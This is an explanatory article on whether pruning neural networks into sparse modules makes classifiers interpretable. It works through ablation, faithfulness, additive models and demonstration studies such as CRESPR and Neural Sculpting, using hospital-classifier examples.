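# Whether sparse, modular neural networks are easier to interpret, and what it takes to show how groups of input features lead to a classification

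## Background: pruning, modules and the claim that they explain a classifier

A neural network classifier is a computer program that takes a list of numbers describing a case (the pixels of an image, say, or a patient's test results) and assigns the case to one of several classes. Pruning means deleting parts of such a network, mostly to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have also hoped that pruning would make networks easier for people to understand. A few recent methods also divide the network into nearly separate groups of units, called modules, and present these groups as an explanation of how the network classifies its inputs.

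### From features to a decision

The numbers that go into a classifier are its features. In a feed-forward network they pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units (many papers call them neurons). A unit multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For features x₁ to xₙ, then, a unit in the first layer has the value

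h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the units of the next layer do the same with the values of h. The last layer has one unit per class and normally leaves out the ReLU. Its values are the logits, and the classifier picks the class with the largest one. The weights and biases come from training, in which an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and nudges each number in whichever direction reduces the error.

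Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used one such network, LeNet-300-100. It takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input, passes them through layers of 300 and 100 units, and outputs ten logits. The network is dense, meaning that every unit receives every value from the layer before. It therefore has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 weights, or about 266,000, which is tiny by current standards.

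Anyone with the file can print the network's weights and redo the arithmetic by hand. People still call such a network a black box because the arithmetic doesn't reduce to anything a reader could hold in mind. Each pixel reaches each logit by 30,000 routes, the ReLUs open and close those routes depending on all the other pixels, and the same units serve all ten digits. Examining the weights one at a time doesn't help much either because, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, one weight can take part in many computations and contribute differently to each.

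### Pruning and recovery training

To prune a dense network, Han and colleagues trained it, deleted every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, and then continued training the remaining weights. This reduced LeNet-300-100 from 267,000 parameters (weights and biases) to 22,000, and its error rate went from 1.64% to 1.59%.

The last step, recovery training, allows many more connections to be removed before accuracy drops. On AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million parameters, accuracy began to drop without retraining once about a third of the connections were left, but with retraining it held until about a tenth were left. Recovery training is usually either finetuning, which continues ordinary training on labelled data, or distillation, which trains the pruned network to reproduce the outputs of the unpruned one. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026)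 tries both.

Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) note in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, that pruning whole units leaves a smaller network that is still essentially dense. Only pruning individual weights thins out the connections among the remaining units, which could let the network split into modules.

Recovery training also changes the surviving weights, so a pruned network with similar accuracy may reach its answers differently from the original. In *SPADE*, Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues accept that sparsity can help interpretation but object to pruning a finished network for this purpose, because pruning alters the network's general behaviour. Anyone applying findings from a pruned classifier to the dense original therefore has to check that they still hold.

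### Three things called sparsity

Researchers use the word "sparse" for three largely unrelated properties, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero. In the pruned LeNet-300-100, 8% of the first layer's weights remain, so an average unit there takes input from about 63 pixels instead of 784. The same connections are missing for every image. From here on, "sparse network" means a network with weight sparsity.

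Activation sparsity means that few units have a nonzero value on any given input. Dense networks have it too, because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Han and colleagues report that on average 38% of the first-layer units in LeNet-300-100 are nonzero, and the set of nonzero units can change from image to image. Hoefler and colleagues call this kind of sparsity ephemeral because it lasts for only one example.

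A network with sparse routing runs only some of its parts on each input. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, contrast this with pruning, which produces another fixed network. The best-known example of sparse routing is the mixture-of-experts layer, common in large language models. A small router scores a set of sub-networks (the experts), and the layer runs the few with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted according to the scores. The language model Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token (a word or piece of a word), and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class these models as weight-dense because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

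Routing may well help interpretation. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or bits of LaTeX code, from the value of a single unit, and this worked better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. They searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gave the mixture models more candidate units, but a comparison between two models of similar total size came out the same way. It is less clear what a whole expert does. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, while Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert covers a collection of separate fine-grained features with no single theme. Both accounts concern which expert runs when, so they don't show whether deleting weights makes a classifier's decisions clearer.

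### Weight graphs and modules

To look for modules, researchers first turn the network into a graph. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every feature, unit and logit is a point. A line joins two points in neighbouring layers if the weight between them is nonzero, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight. The graph leaves out the biases and the signs of the weights, so it doesn't show whether a weight pushes a value up or down.

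A module is a group of points with strong connections among themselves and weak or few connections to the rest. Units in the same layer have no direct connections, so a module normally runs across layers, from some of the features towards the logits. Suppose a hospital classifier sorts patients into "admit" and "send home" from four measurements. After pruning, temperature and white cell count feed only unit A, and blood pressure and pulse feed only unit B. A and B each pass through one further unit on the way to the "admit" logit. This network has two modules, and the features that enter through the same module (temperature with white cell count, blood pressure with pulse) form a feature subgroup. These pairings make "infection" and "circulation" very tempting labels for the modules.

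Structural modularity is how cleanly the network's graph divides in this way. Functional specialization is how far the modules do different parts of the task, and it isn't part of the definition of a module. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* states that its notion of modularity depends only on the learned weights, not on the training data or the values the units take. Modularity is still attractive because, if a system is made of modules, an engineer can study them one at a time and combine the findings. The paper's successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), still describes this benefit as a hope.

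### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues found a good example in a sparse language model trained on Python code. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A "quote detector" unit is active at any opening quote. A "quote type" unit is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the quote detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the point where the string ends. The full circuit has 12 nodes (units, or individual inputs and outputs of the model's other components) and 9 connections.

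Circuits and modules are easy to confuse. Modules divide the whole network according to its weights. A circuit is the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, and researchers find it by intervening on the network and observing how that behaviour changes. It may be part of one module or span several.

The standard way to interfere is ablation, which means replacing a unit's value with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose unit A in the hospital network has the values 1, 2 and 9 for three patients, and the next unit outputs max(0, A − 3). For the third patient, this pathway adds 6 to the "admit" logit.

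- Zero ablation sets A to 0. The pathway now adds nothing, a drop of 6.
- Mean ablation sets A to its average, 4. The pathway adds 1, a drop of 5.
- Resample ablation sets A to its value for a patient drawn at random. Over the three patients the pathway adds 0, 0 and 6, which averages 2, a drop of 4.

The network, the unit and the patient are the same throughout. The last two numbers differ for the reason described in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Mean ablation inserts the average value, while resample ablation averages the effects of many values, and in a nonlinear network the two results can differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) argues for using the mean rather than zero because zero has no special meaning as a value. Zero can also push a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. Partly for that reason, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*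 (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concentrates on mean and resample ablation, which both keep whatever is constant across the inputs and remove what varies.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. For circuits, researchers often measure it as the percentage of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. In a much-studied test, the language model GPT-2 has to finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". If the full model gives "Mary" a logit 4 points above "John", and the circuit alone puts it 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference.

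Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can change a good deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric and the set of inputs that supplies the replacement values among the things that affect the outcome. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they ablated the network.

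### The claim at issue

*CRESPR* (2024) describes a pruning method of the same name that divides a network into modules with mostly internal connections. According to the abstract, this "clearly shows how subgroups of input features are processed through a DNN" (deep neural network) and how they contribute to the classification. That would be a process-level explanation, which covers the intermediate steps as well as which inputs mattered.

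Researchers have never agreed on whether sparsity makes neural networks easier to interpret. Hoefler and colleagues note that early work reported better interpretability after pruning networks with tens to hundreds of parameters, but in 2021 they considered the question open for networks with millions. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, still describes better interpretability as an expectation that needs testing.

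The claim is uncertain because the weight graph may not show how the network reaches its decision. In the hospital network, for example, training could give unit A a bias so negative that its total is below zero for every patient. The ReLU would then always output 0, and the decision would depend only on blood pressure and pulse. But the "infection" module would look the same, with thick lines from temperature and white cell count, because the graph doesn't show biases. A thin line between two modules can also carry a lot of influence if the unit at its start takes large values. Most real cases will be less extreme, but we can't rule these out from the graph alone.

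Several kinds of evidence bear on that, and they can settle rather different things.

- Demonstrations, in which researchers prune a network until they can draw its modules, can establish that readable drawings exist at a tolerable accuracy. A single drawing leaves open how typical it is and whether the decisions follow it.
- Measurements of the weight graph can establish whether a network is more modular than chance would make it. Combined with tests of what each module does, preferably on tasks where the experimenter knows which features belong together, they can also bring out whether separate modules do separate jobs.
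- Networks that are sparse or modular from the start of training show what sparsity can achieve when the weights form under that constraint, and what it costs in performance.
- Interventions such as ablation test whether the output really depends on the part of the network that the explanation points to.
- Controlled comparisons of sparse and dense networks can separate the effect of pruning from that of the recovery training that comes after it.
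- Repeated training from different random starting weights tests whether the same modules come back. If they don't, the drawing may be true of one network and still say little about the problem that the network solves.
- Studies with people can find out whether anyone understands a sparse network better or predicts its behaviour more accurately. They can't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an unfaithful explanation can still improve people's performance, as long as it happens to look more convincing when the model is right.

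## Theory: what an explanation of the decision process has to establish

Suppose a diagram of the pruned hospital network has the caption, "Blood pressure and pulse enter through module B, which measures circulation and took 1 point off this patient's score for admission." The caption contains four claims, and good evidence for one can leave the others unsupported.

- The path claim: a chain of nonzero weights leads from blood pressure and pulse, through module B, to the "admit" logit.
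- The effect claim: for this patient, the two measurements changed the logit by a given amount, compared with some stated alternative.
- The naming claim: B computes a quantity that has a name, such as "circulation".
- The prediction claim: anyone who knows this account can say in advance what the network will output after a change nobody has tried yet, such as a new pulse reading or a value of B copied from another patient.

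These claims get harder to establish in roughly that order. The order is only rough because the naming claim can hold when the effect is zero. For example, a module can track temperature perfectly while the later weights keep its output from affecting the classification. Supporting the word "contribute" in CRESPR's abstract requires the effect claim, and supporting "processed" requires a description of the steps that is good enough to predict with.

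### What the connections prove on their own

If no path leads from a feature to a logit, the feature can't influence that logit on any input, because each unit's value depends only on the values that feed into it. Findings about neural networks are rarely this certain, and this one requires no test cases or ablations. If pruning has cut every connection from a patient's postcode, the postcode itself can't affect the decision, although other features, such as income, may stand in for it.

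An input feature can have a path to the logit and still have no effect on it. For example, two units might both compute max(0, x₁) and enter the logit with weights 1 and −1, so their contributions cancel for every value of x₁.

The weights do limit how much a unit can affect the output. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove an upper bound, calculated by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. When the unit's value changes, the output changes by at most this sum times the size of the change. The bound can be far too high. For x₁ in the cancelling pair, it allows the logit to change by 2 when x₁ changes by 1, but the real effect is zero.

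Fully separate modules allow a more useful conclusion. Suppose the features fall into m subgroups, each with its own module, and no weight joins hidden units of different modules. Write sₖ for the feature values in subgroup k. The first two layers of module k are then

hₖ⁽¹⁾ = max(0, Wₖ⁽¹⁾sₖ + bₖ⁽¹⁾)

hₖ⁽²⁾ = max(0, Wₖ⁽²⁾hₖ⁽¹⁾ + bₖ⁽²⁾)

where W stands for the weights inside the module and b for its biases. The first layer depends only on sₖ. The second depends only on the first, so it too depends only on sₖ, and the same step carries through to the last hidden layer, L. A logit has no ReLU, so with v for its weights it is

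logit = b + v₁·h₁⁽ᴸ⁾ + … + vₘ·hₘ⁽ᴸ⁾ = b + f₁(s₁) + … + fₘ(sₘ)

So each logit is a sum of one function per subgroup. In the hospital network, the "admit" logit is a constant plus a function of temperature and white cell count plus a function of blood pressure and pulse. A given blood pressure and pulse therefore add the same amount to the logit at every temperature. If each logit also receives input from only one module, it depends on a single subgroup, and the classifier combines information from different subgroups only when it compares logits.

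Tsang and colleagues prove a more general version. They define a set of features as interacting if no sum of functions, each leaving out at least one of those features, can reproduce the network's output. Interacting features must all feed into some common hidden unit on the way to the output. Features that do so usually interact, but not always.

The sum gives logits, not probabilities. With two classes, the probability of admission depends on the gap between the two logits. Adding 2 to a gap of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but adding 2 to a gap of 5 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.9%. An explanation that gives each subgroup a fixed number of percentage points is therefore wrong even for a perfectly separated network.

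In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) build this structure in from the start by giving each feature its own small network. Anyone can plot each feature's contribution against its value. Together the plots describe the model completely, because reading one number off each curve and adding the bias gives the network's score. The effect claim therefore needs no further experiment. A similar plot is still possible for a module with two features, as a surface, but not for one with sixty.

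### When the modules are only mostly separate

CRESPR's modules have mostly internal connections, and "mostly" is enough to break the derivation. Take a small version of the hospital network in which x₁ is temperature in degrees above normal, x₂ is the white cell count above normal, x₃ is blood pressure and x₄ is pulse:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃)

B = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

"admit" logit = 2A − B

The only crossing connection runs from blood pressure into A and has a weight of 0.1. The absolute values of the weights into A and B add up to 4.1, so this connection accounts for 2.4% of the total. For a patient with x = (1, 1, 100, 99), A is 12, B is 1 and the logit is 23. Without the crossing connection, A is 2 and the logit is 3.

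Temperature and white cell count supply 4 points of the high score, while blood pressure supplies 20 through the supposedly unrelated module. A reader who judged by the thickness of the lines would wrongly attribute the score to infection.

The figure of 20 depends on the comparison, because deleting the connection has the same effect on A as setting blood pressure to zero, which no living patient has. If every patient had a blood pressure of exactly 100, the connection would add a constant 20 points, and recovery training could move that constant into the bias without changing any decisions. But blood pressure varies, and a difference of 20 between two patients' blood pressures moves the logit by 4 points through A, as much as this patient's temperature and white cell count contribute together. The connection therefore still matters in a realistic comparison, but less than deleting it suggests.

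Line thickness also depends on the units of measurement. If the hospital records blood pressure in hundreds, the crossing weight has to be 10 instead of 0.1 to give the same output. Putting all features on a common scale before training solves this for the inputs, but the values inside the network can still be on different scales.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from a similar example, in which a small weight on a large input matters more than a large weight on a small one. They note that in language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few internal values are around 100 times larger than the rest. They therefore scored each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input. When they deleted half the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B without retraining, average accuracy on seven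 tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% using this score, and to 46.9% using absolute value alone. The size of a weight was therefore a poor guide to whether this model needed the connection, though the spread of values in a small medical classifier may well be milder.

When modules are almost separate, limits on the size of the inputs can limit how much unintended input reaches each module. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) proposes a network with several pathways, each meant to take a single feature. Training selects the feature through positive weights that add up to 1, so the other features always contribute slightly. The method also assumes that every feature stays within a fixed bound. If the unwanted weights in a pathway add up to 0.001 and no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, the other features can't contribute more than 0.001 to that pathway. A diagram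 of mostly separate modules needs a similar number beside it, calculated from the values that actually pass along the connections between modules.

### Subgroups that interact need a join

Completely separate modules can't express every rule, because their combined output is a sum of one function per subgroup. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for its drug pumps. Let a be 1 if the patient's prescription calls for the drug and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the pump is running and 0 if not. The alarm should sound when exactly one of a and b is 1, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The prescription data and the pump data enter through separate modules.

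The classifier sounds the alarm when the "alarm" logit exceeds the "no alarm" logit. Both logits are sums of one function per subgroup, so their difference is too:

d(a, b) = c + f(a) + g(b)

Adding up the two cases in which a and b agree gives

d(0, 0) + d(1, 1) = 2c + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1)

and the two cases in which they differ, d(0, 1) + d(1, 0), have exactly the same total. A correct alarm needs d to be negative in both cases of agreement, which makes the total negative, and positive in both cases of disagreement, which makes it positive. No total can be both. The proof assumes nothing about f and g, so larger modules or longer training wouldn't help.

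Many rules that combine subgroups remain possible. "Both" works with d = a + b − 1.5, and "at least one" works with d = a + b − 0.5. XOR needs a hidden unit that takes input from both sides. One is enough:

d = a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1) − 0.5

This gives 0.5 when exactly one of the inputs is 1 and −0.5 otherwise. The shared unit is a join, and it implements the rule. The two modules only pass their inputs along, so an engineer with a perfect description of both would learn nothing about when the alarm sounds. In the worst case, every module copies its features unchanged into a large shared layer that does all the computation, and a drawing of the network still shows distinct subgroups. Joins can also be less obvious. In *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), for example, each sub-network takes one group of features, but a gate that also takes in the features sets how much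 each sub-network counts.

How much accuracy a model loses by not combining features depends on the data. Agarwal and colleagues compared additive models, which give each feature its own network, with unrestricted networks. At predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model scored 0.830 out of a maximum of 1, and the unrestricted network scored 0.832. At predicting Californian house prices, the additive model's typical error was 14% larger, probably in part because latitude and longitude identify a neighbourhood only in combination. Modules with several features each would probably lose less accuracy, if the features that interact are in the same module.

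The equation behind the XOR proof also works as a test. The test swaps one subgroup of measurements between two patients and compares the total of the two original logits with the total of the two swapped ones. Any difference proves that the subgroups interact. But equal totals don't prove that the drawing is right. In the example with the crossing connection, A stays above zero for any realistic patient, so its ReLU never outputs zero and the logit is still a sum of one function per subgroup. The test would find no difference, even though the "infection" module would still carry 20 points of blood pressure.

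### Dividing the credit

Even in a fully separated network, the logits don't uniquely determine the size of each module's contribution. Adding 5 to module A's function and subtracting 5 from module B's leaves every logit unchanged. The statement "B took 1 point off the score" therefore needs a baseline for B. Agarwal and colleagues shift each function so that it averages zero over the training data, and collect the constants in a single bias. A contribution of −1 from B then means 1 point below B's average.

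Robert Kübler's KDnuggets tutorial, *Interpretable Neural Networks with PyTorch*, contains an example of the problem. Kübler trained a network with one block per feature on invented data that follow y = 3x₁ + 2x₂² + x₃³, plus noise. For the input (2, −2, 0), he read contributions of 5, 9 and 0 off the three curves. The true terms are 6, 8 and 0, and both sets add up to 14. Moving a constant of 1 from the first curve to the second would produce this difference, but so would a small error in reading the charts.

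Adding the same function of pulse to every class's logit also leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. So knowing that a module adds 6 points to "admit" isn't enough to explain a decision, because the module may add 6 points to "send home" as well.

If the subgroups share no features, only constants can be shifted between their contributions to a single logit. Suppose f_A + f_B and g_A + g_B agree on all inputs. Then f_A − g_A equals g_B − f_B. The left side depends only on A's features and the right side only on B's, so both must be constant. But this argument requires that every combination of the two subgroups' values can occur. If temperature and pulse always rose and fell together, one network could use temperature and another pulse, and their outputs could still match for every real patient.

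When subgroups overlap, so that pulse, for example, belongs to two modules, moving any function of pulse from one module to the other leaves the output unchanged. Each module of a given network still adds a definite amount to the output, but it is arbitrary how much of the result one attributes to pulse alone and how much to pulse in combination with other features.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how misleading this can be with two features that are either 0 or 1. Let u be 1 when the features differ and −1 when they agree. Then

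x₁ AND x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25u

x₁ OR x₂ = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25u

Written this way, the rules "both features are needed" and "either feature will do" have the same separate effects for each feature, and their interactions are the same XOR pattern with opposite signs, although the rules sound very different. The paper also gives four additive models that look contradictory but compute the same function, and reports contradictions of this kind in models trained on real data.

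Lengerich and colleagues recommend the functional ANOVA as a remedy. It attributes as much as possible to single features and only the remainder to combinations. This division is unique only for a stated population. For x₁ AND x₂, with the two features independent, the separate effect of x₁ is 0.5 if x₂ equals 1 in half of all cases and 0.9 if x₂ equals 1 in 90% of cases. A hospital that starts to see different patients would therefore have to recompute its explanation, even though the network hasn't changed.

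### Names and predictions

Knowing what a module adds doesn't settle what to call it. A function that rises with temperature and white cell count fits the names "infection" and "inflammation" equally well. If all inflamed patients on a ward have infections, you couldn't tell from the module's values which name is right. You would need patients with inflammation and no infection. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that nobody can tell sentiment from topic inside a language model without cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.

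Interpretability claims can be sorted by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From weakest to strongest, associational claims concern what occurs together, interventional claims concern what happens after a change, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a weaker type of claim doesn't support a stronger one. For example, a label that correctly predicts when a unit is active is associational evidence, so it doesn't establish how the unit affects the output. An ablation that changes a behaviour shows only its effect on the inputs tested, and other parts of the network might matter just as much.

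The effect claim about one patient is counterfactual. It is fairly easy to test for a small classifier whose output follows exactly from its input, because anyone can rerun the classifier on the same patient's data with one value changed. But Joshi and colleagues caution that the result doesn't carry over to other inputs without a model of how the parts depend on one another, and the prediction claim requires it to carry over.

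Suppose the patient's blood pressure drops from 100 to 60 in the network with the crossing connection. According to the drawing, A should stay at 12 and B should fall from 1 to 0, so the logit should rise from 23 to 24. In fact, A falls to 8 and the logit falls to 16, so the prediction is wrong in both direction and size. Researchers use intervention tests on circuits to look for errors of this kind.

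A correct prediction about the network can still be a poor guide to medicine. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. A plot from an additive model could show the lower predicted risk exactly, and a doctor who read it as a fact about asthma would draw a dangerous conclusion.

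### Transparency, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers had names for several of these distinctions before anyone proposed modular pruning as an explanation. Lipton divides transparency into three properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Simulatability makes the effect claim easy to check by hand and helps with the prediction claim, but it doesn't supply names. Pruning clearly improves simulatability, but often not by enough. The pruned LeNet-300-100 has 22,000 parameters, and at ten seconds per multiplication a person would need about 61 hours to classify one digit. Lipton considers no type of model inherently simulatable, since a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a huge decision tree.

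Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It extends the naming claim to all parts of the model. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too quickly, even for linear models. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably reaches a unique solution. None of the four claims about a finished network depends on it, but it is relevant to whether a second training run would produce the same modules. The term's meaning has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose calculation from input to output can be inspected, which includes any network whose weights are public.

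In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge, any of which a person can have without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. It corresponds to the naming and prediction claims. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program carries out that algorithm, including how its parts work together. A drawing of the modules provides the first part of this knowledge, the path claim. Creel doubts that a map of the parts is enough when they are as small and numerous as the units of a deep network. Someone with all the weights can trace every unit's response to an image and still not know how much each unit contributed or why the answer was correct.

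Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware. The effect claim requires this knowledge. If a clerk enters the example patient's blood pressure in kilopascals, as 13.3 instead of 100, the logit drops from 23 to about 6.7, even though the weight graph is unchanged. Creel also argues that following one input through a program can't replace understanding the whole program, because some paths are much simpler than others. A worked example with one patient has the same weakness.

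Each of the four claims can be judged for faithfulness, which is whether it is true of the network, and for plausibility, which is whether it convinces its audience. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. The two are probably easiest to confuse in the naming claim, because doctors already know that blood pressure and pulse belong together and will accept the name "circulation" before anyone has tested it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also want researchers to test models described as "inherently interpretable" in the same way as any others.

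Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness, but left open how well they hold. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Another is that different parts of the input contribute independently. Fully separate modules satisfy this independence assumption exactly between subgroups, but not within them.

The remaining assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It suits explanations that only rank the inputs, but it causes trouble for process-level ones. Take the network with the crossing connection again, and build a second network in which blood pressure reaches the logit through its own unit in module B:

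A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 50)

B = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

C = max(0, x₃)

"admit" logit = 2A − B + 0.2C − 100

For the example patient this again gives 23, and the two networks agree on every realistic patient. In the second network, the modules are completely separate and the drawing is correct. In the first, the drawing doesn't show that 20 points in the "infection" module come from blood pressure. A test based on this assumption would reject any method that explained the two networks differently, even though a correct account of how they reach their decisions must do so.

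## Demonstrations: networks pruned until their modules can be drawn

Between about 2020 and 2024, several research groups pruned small networks until they could draw them, then tried to work out from the drawings how the networks reached their outputs. Tianyu Kang, Wei Ding and Ping Chen, who developed *CRESPR*, are the most confident about the result. They write in their abstract that revealing a network's inner workings in this way "undoubtedly leads to better interpretability".

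The abstract offers much more evidence for accuracy than for interpretability. It reports that *CRESPR* beat the best existing pruning methods in experiments with several architectures and datasets when only a small or tiny fraction of the weights remained. For interpretability, it refers to one concrete example.

One example is enough to prove that a readable network exists. Other demonstrations from the same years provide more evidence about how typical such networks are and whether people name the modules correctly.

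### Why modular networks might survive heavy pruning

*CRESPR* also gives a mathematical reason to prune into modules, based on the Hessian matrix. The Hessian describes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It has an entry Hᵢⱼ for each pair of weights, which records how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of the other. At the end of training, tiny changes to single weights barely alter the loss, so the standard estimate of what deletion costs uses these entries:

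increase in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

Both sums run over the deleted weights. Take the cancelling pair from the theory above, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and suppose the loss is (w₁ + w₂)². Every entry of the Hessian is then 2. Deleting w₁ alone raises the loss by ½ × 2 = 1, but deleting both raises it by ½ × (2 − 2 − 2 + 2) = 0. The cost of deleting a weight therefore depends on which other weights go with it, and it makes sense to plan deletions in groups. (The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and deleting nearly all the weights isn't a small change.)

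Kang, Ding and Chen use the Hessian to explain why sparse networks with a modular structure keep their performance better, especially under extreme pruning. Their argument is about accuracy and has no bearing on whether anyone can tell from the modules how the network reaches a decision.

### A sparse network that was still hard to read

An early experiment tested the effect of sparsity alone on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The trained network had 26,432 weights and an accuracy of just over 95%. The researchers then pruned it by the "lottery ticket" method, which deletes some weights, resets the rest to their values from before training, and trains them again. This left 539 weights, about 2% of the original. Accuracy fell to 90.5%, so the network made roughly twice as many mistakes.

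The researchers drew this network as a flow graph, with a point for each arithmetic step (such as an addition or a ReLU) and a line for each value passed from one step to another. The graph had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and the researchers found it difficult to extract any insight from it.

Changing how the network was drawn made it easier to read. In the first layer, a small image of each unit's weights can replace the points and lines that represent its arithmetic. The researchers also drew a separate graph for each digit, although this hid which units several digits share. Some of the weight images showed recognizable shapes, while others looked like random pixels, and the layers after the first were still hard to follow.

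An image can display 784 weights as easily as 20, so the researchers next pruned every layer except the first. The resulting network kept 95% of its weights and reached an accuracy of 93.5%. Its flow graph was much simpler, though it was less clear what each image detected. It had over 40 times as many weights as the earlier, less readable network. This approach worked only because the inputs were pixels. Sixty blood test results don't form a picture, so a medical classifier would probably need a sparse first layer.

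A network with few weights can also require a large drawing. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so one surviving weight can produce hundreds of lines. The researchers pruned such a network to 187 weights, which reduced its accuracy to 80%, but the graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 points.

Their clearest finding came from a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. After pruning, no path led from the cart's velocity to the output, yet the network still achieved the maximum score. This is the most secure kind of path claim, because an input with no path to the output cannot affect it. The result does not show whether the original network also ignored the cart's velocity.

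### Recovering structure that the experimenter put in

Nobody knows which pixels of a handwritten digit belong together, so a drawing of a digit classifier's modules can't be checked against a correct grouping. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) avoided this problem by using tasks designed with a known structure. Most were Boolean functions, which use gates such as AND and OR to turn one string of zeros and ones into another. The gates formed sub-functions, which a good method should recover as modules. Some sub-functions had separate inputs, while others produced a result that several later steps reused.

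Ordinary training didn't always reveal this structure. In one task, outputs y₁ and y₂ depended only on x₁ and x₂, while y₃ and y₄ depended only on x₃ and x₄. Patil and colleagues trained dense networks that got every case right. For each input and output, they measured the strength of the connecting paths with the same sum of weight products that Tsang and colleagues use in their bound. The sums were significantly smaller between unrelated inputs and outputs in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. A dense network can therefore compute two separate functions perfectly even when this measure of its weights doesn't show that they are separate.

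Patil and colleagues' remedy has four steps:

1. Prune units. Estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden unit output zero, remove the units with the lowest scores, and retrain. Repeat this until the network can't regain its original accuracy, then return to the last version that could and continue in smaller steps, down to single units.
2. Prune connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.
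3. Within each layer, group the units that lead to similar sets of units in later layers.
4. Merge two groups in neighbouring layers into one module if at least 90% of the connections leaving the earlier group go to the later one, and at least 90% of the connections entering the later group come from the earlier one.

The order of pruning matters. When Patil and colleagues pruned only connections, the networks separated unrelated inputs correctly but used too many units for a shared sub-function. They suspect that the early rounds remove a few connections from every unit, leaving no unit with enough connections to compute the shared result. The grouping in step 3 differs from spectral clustering, the method in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which divides the whole weight graph at once.

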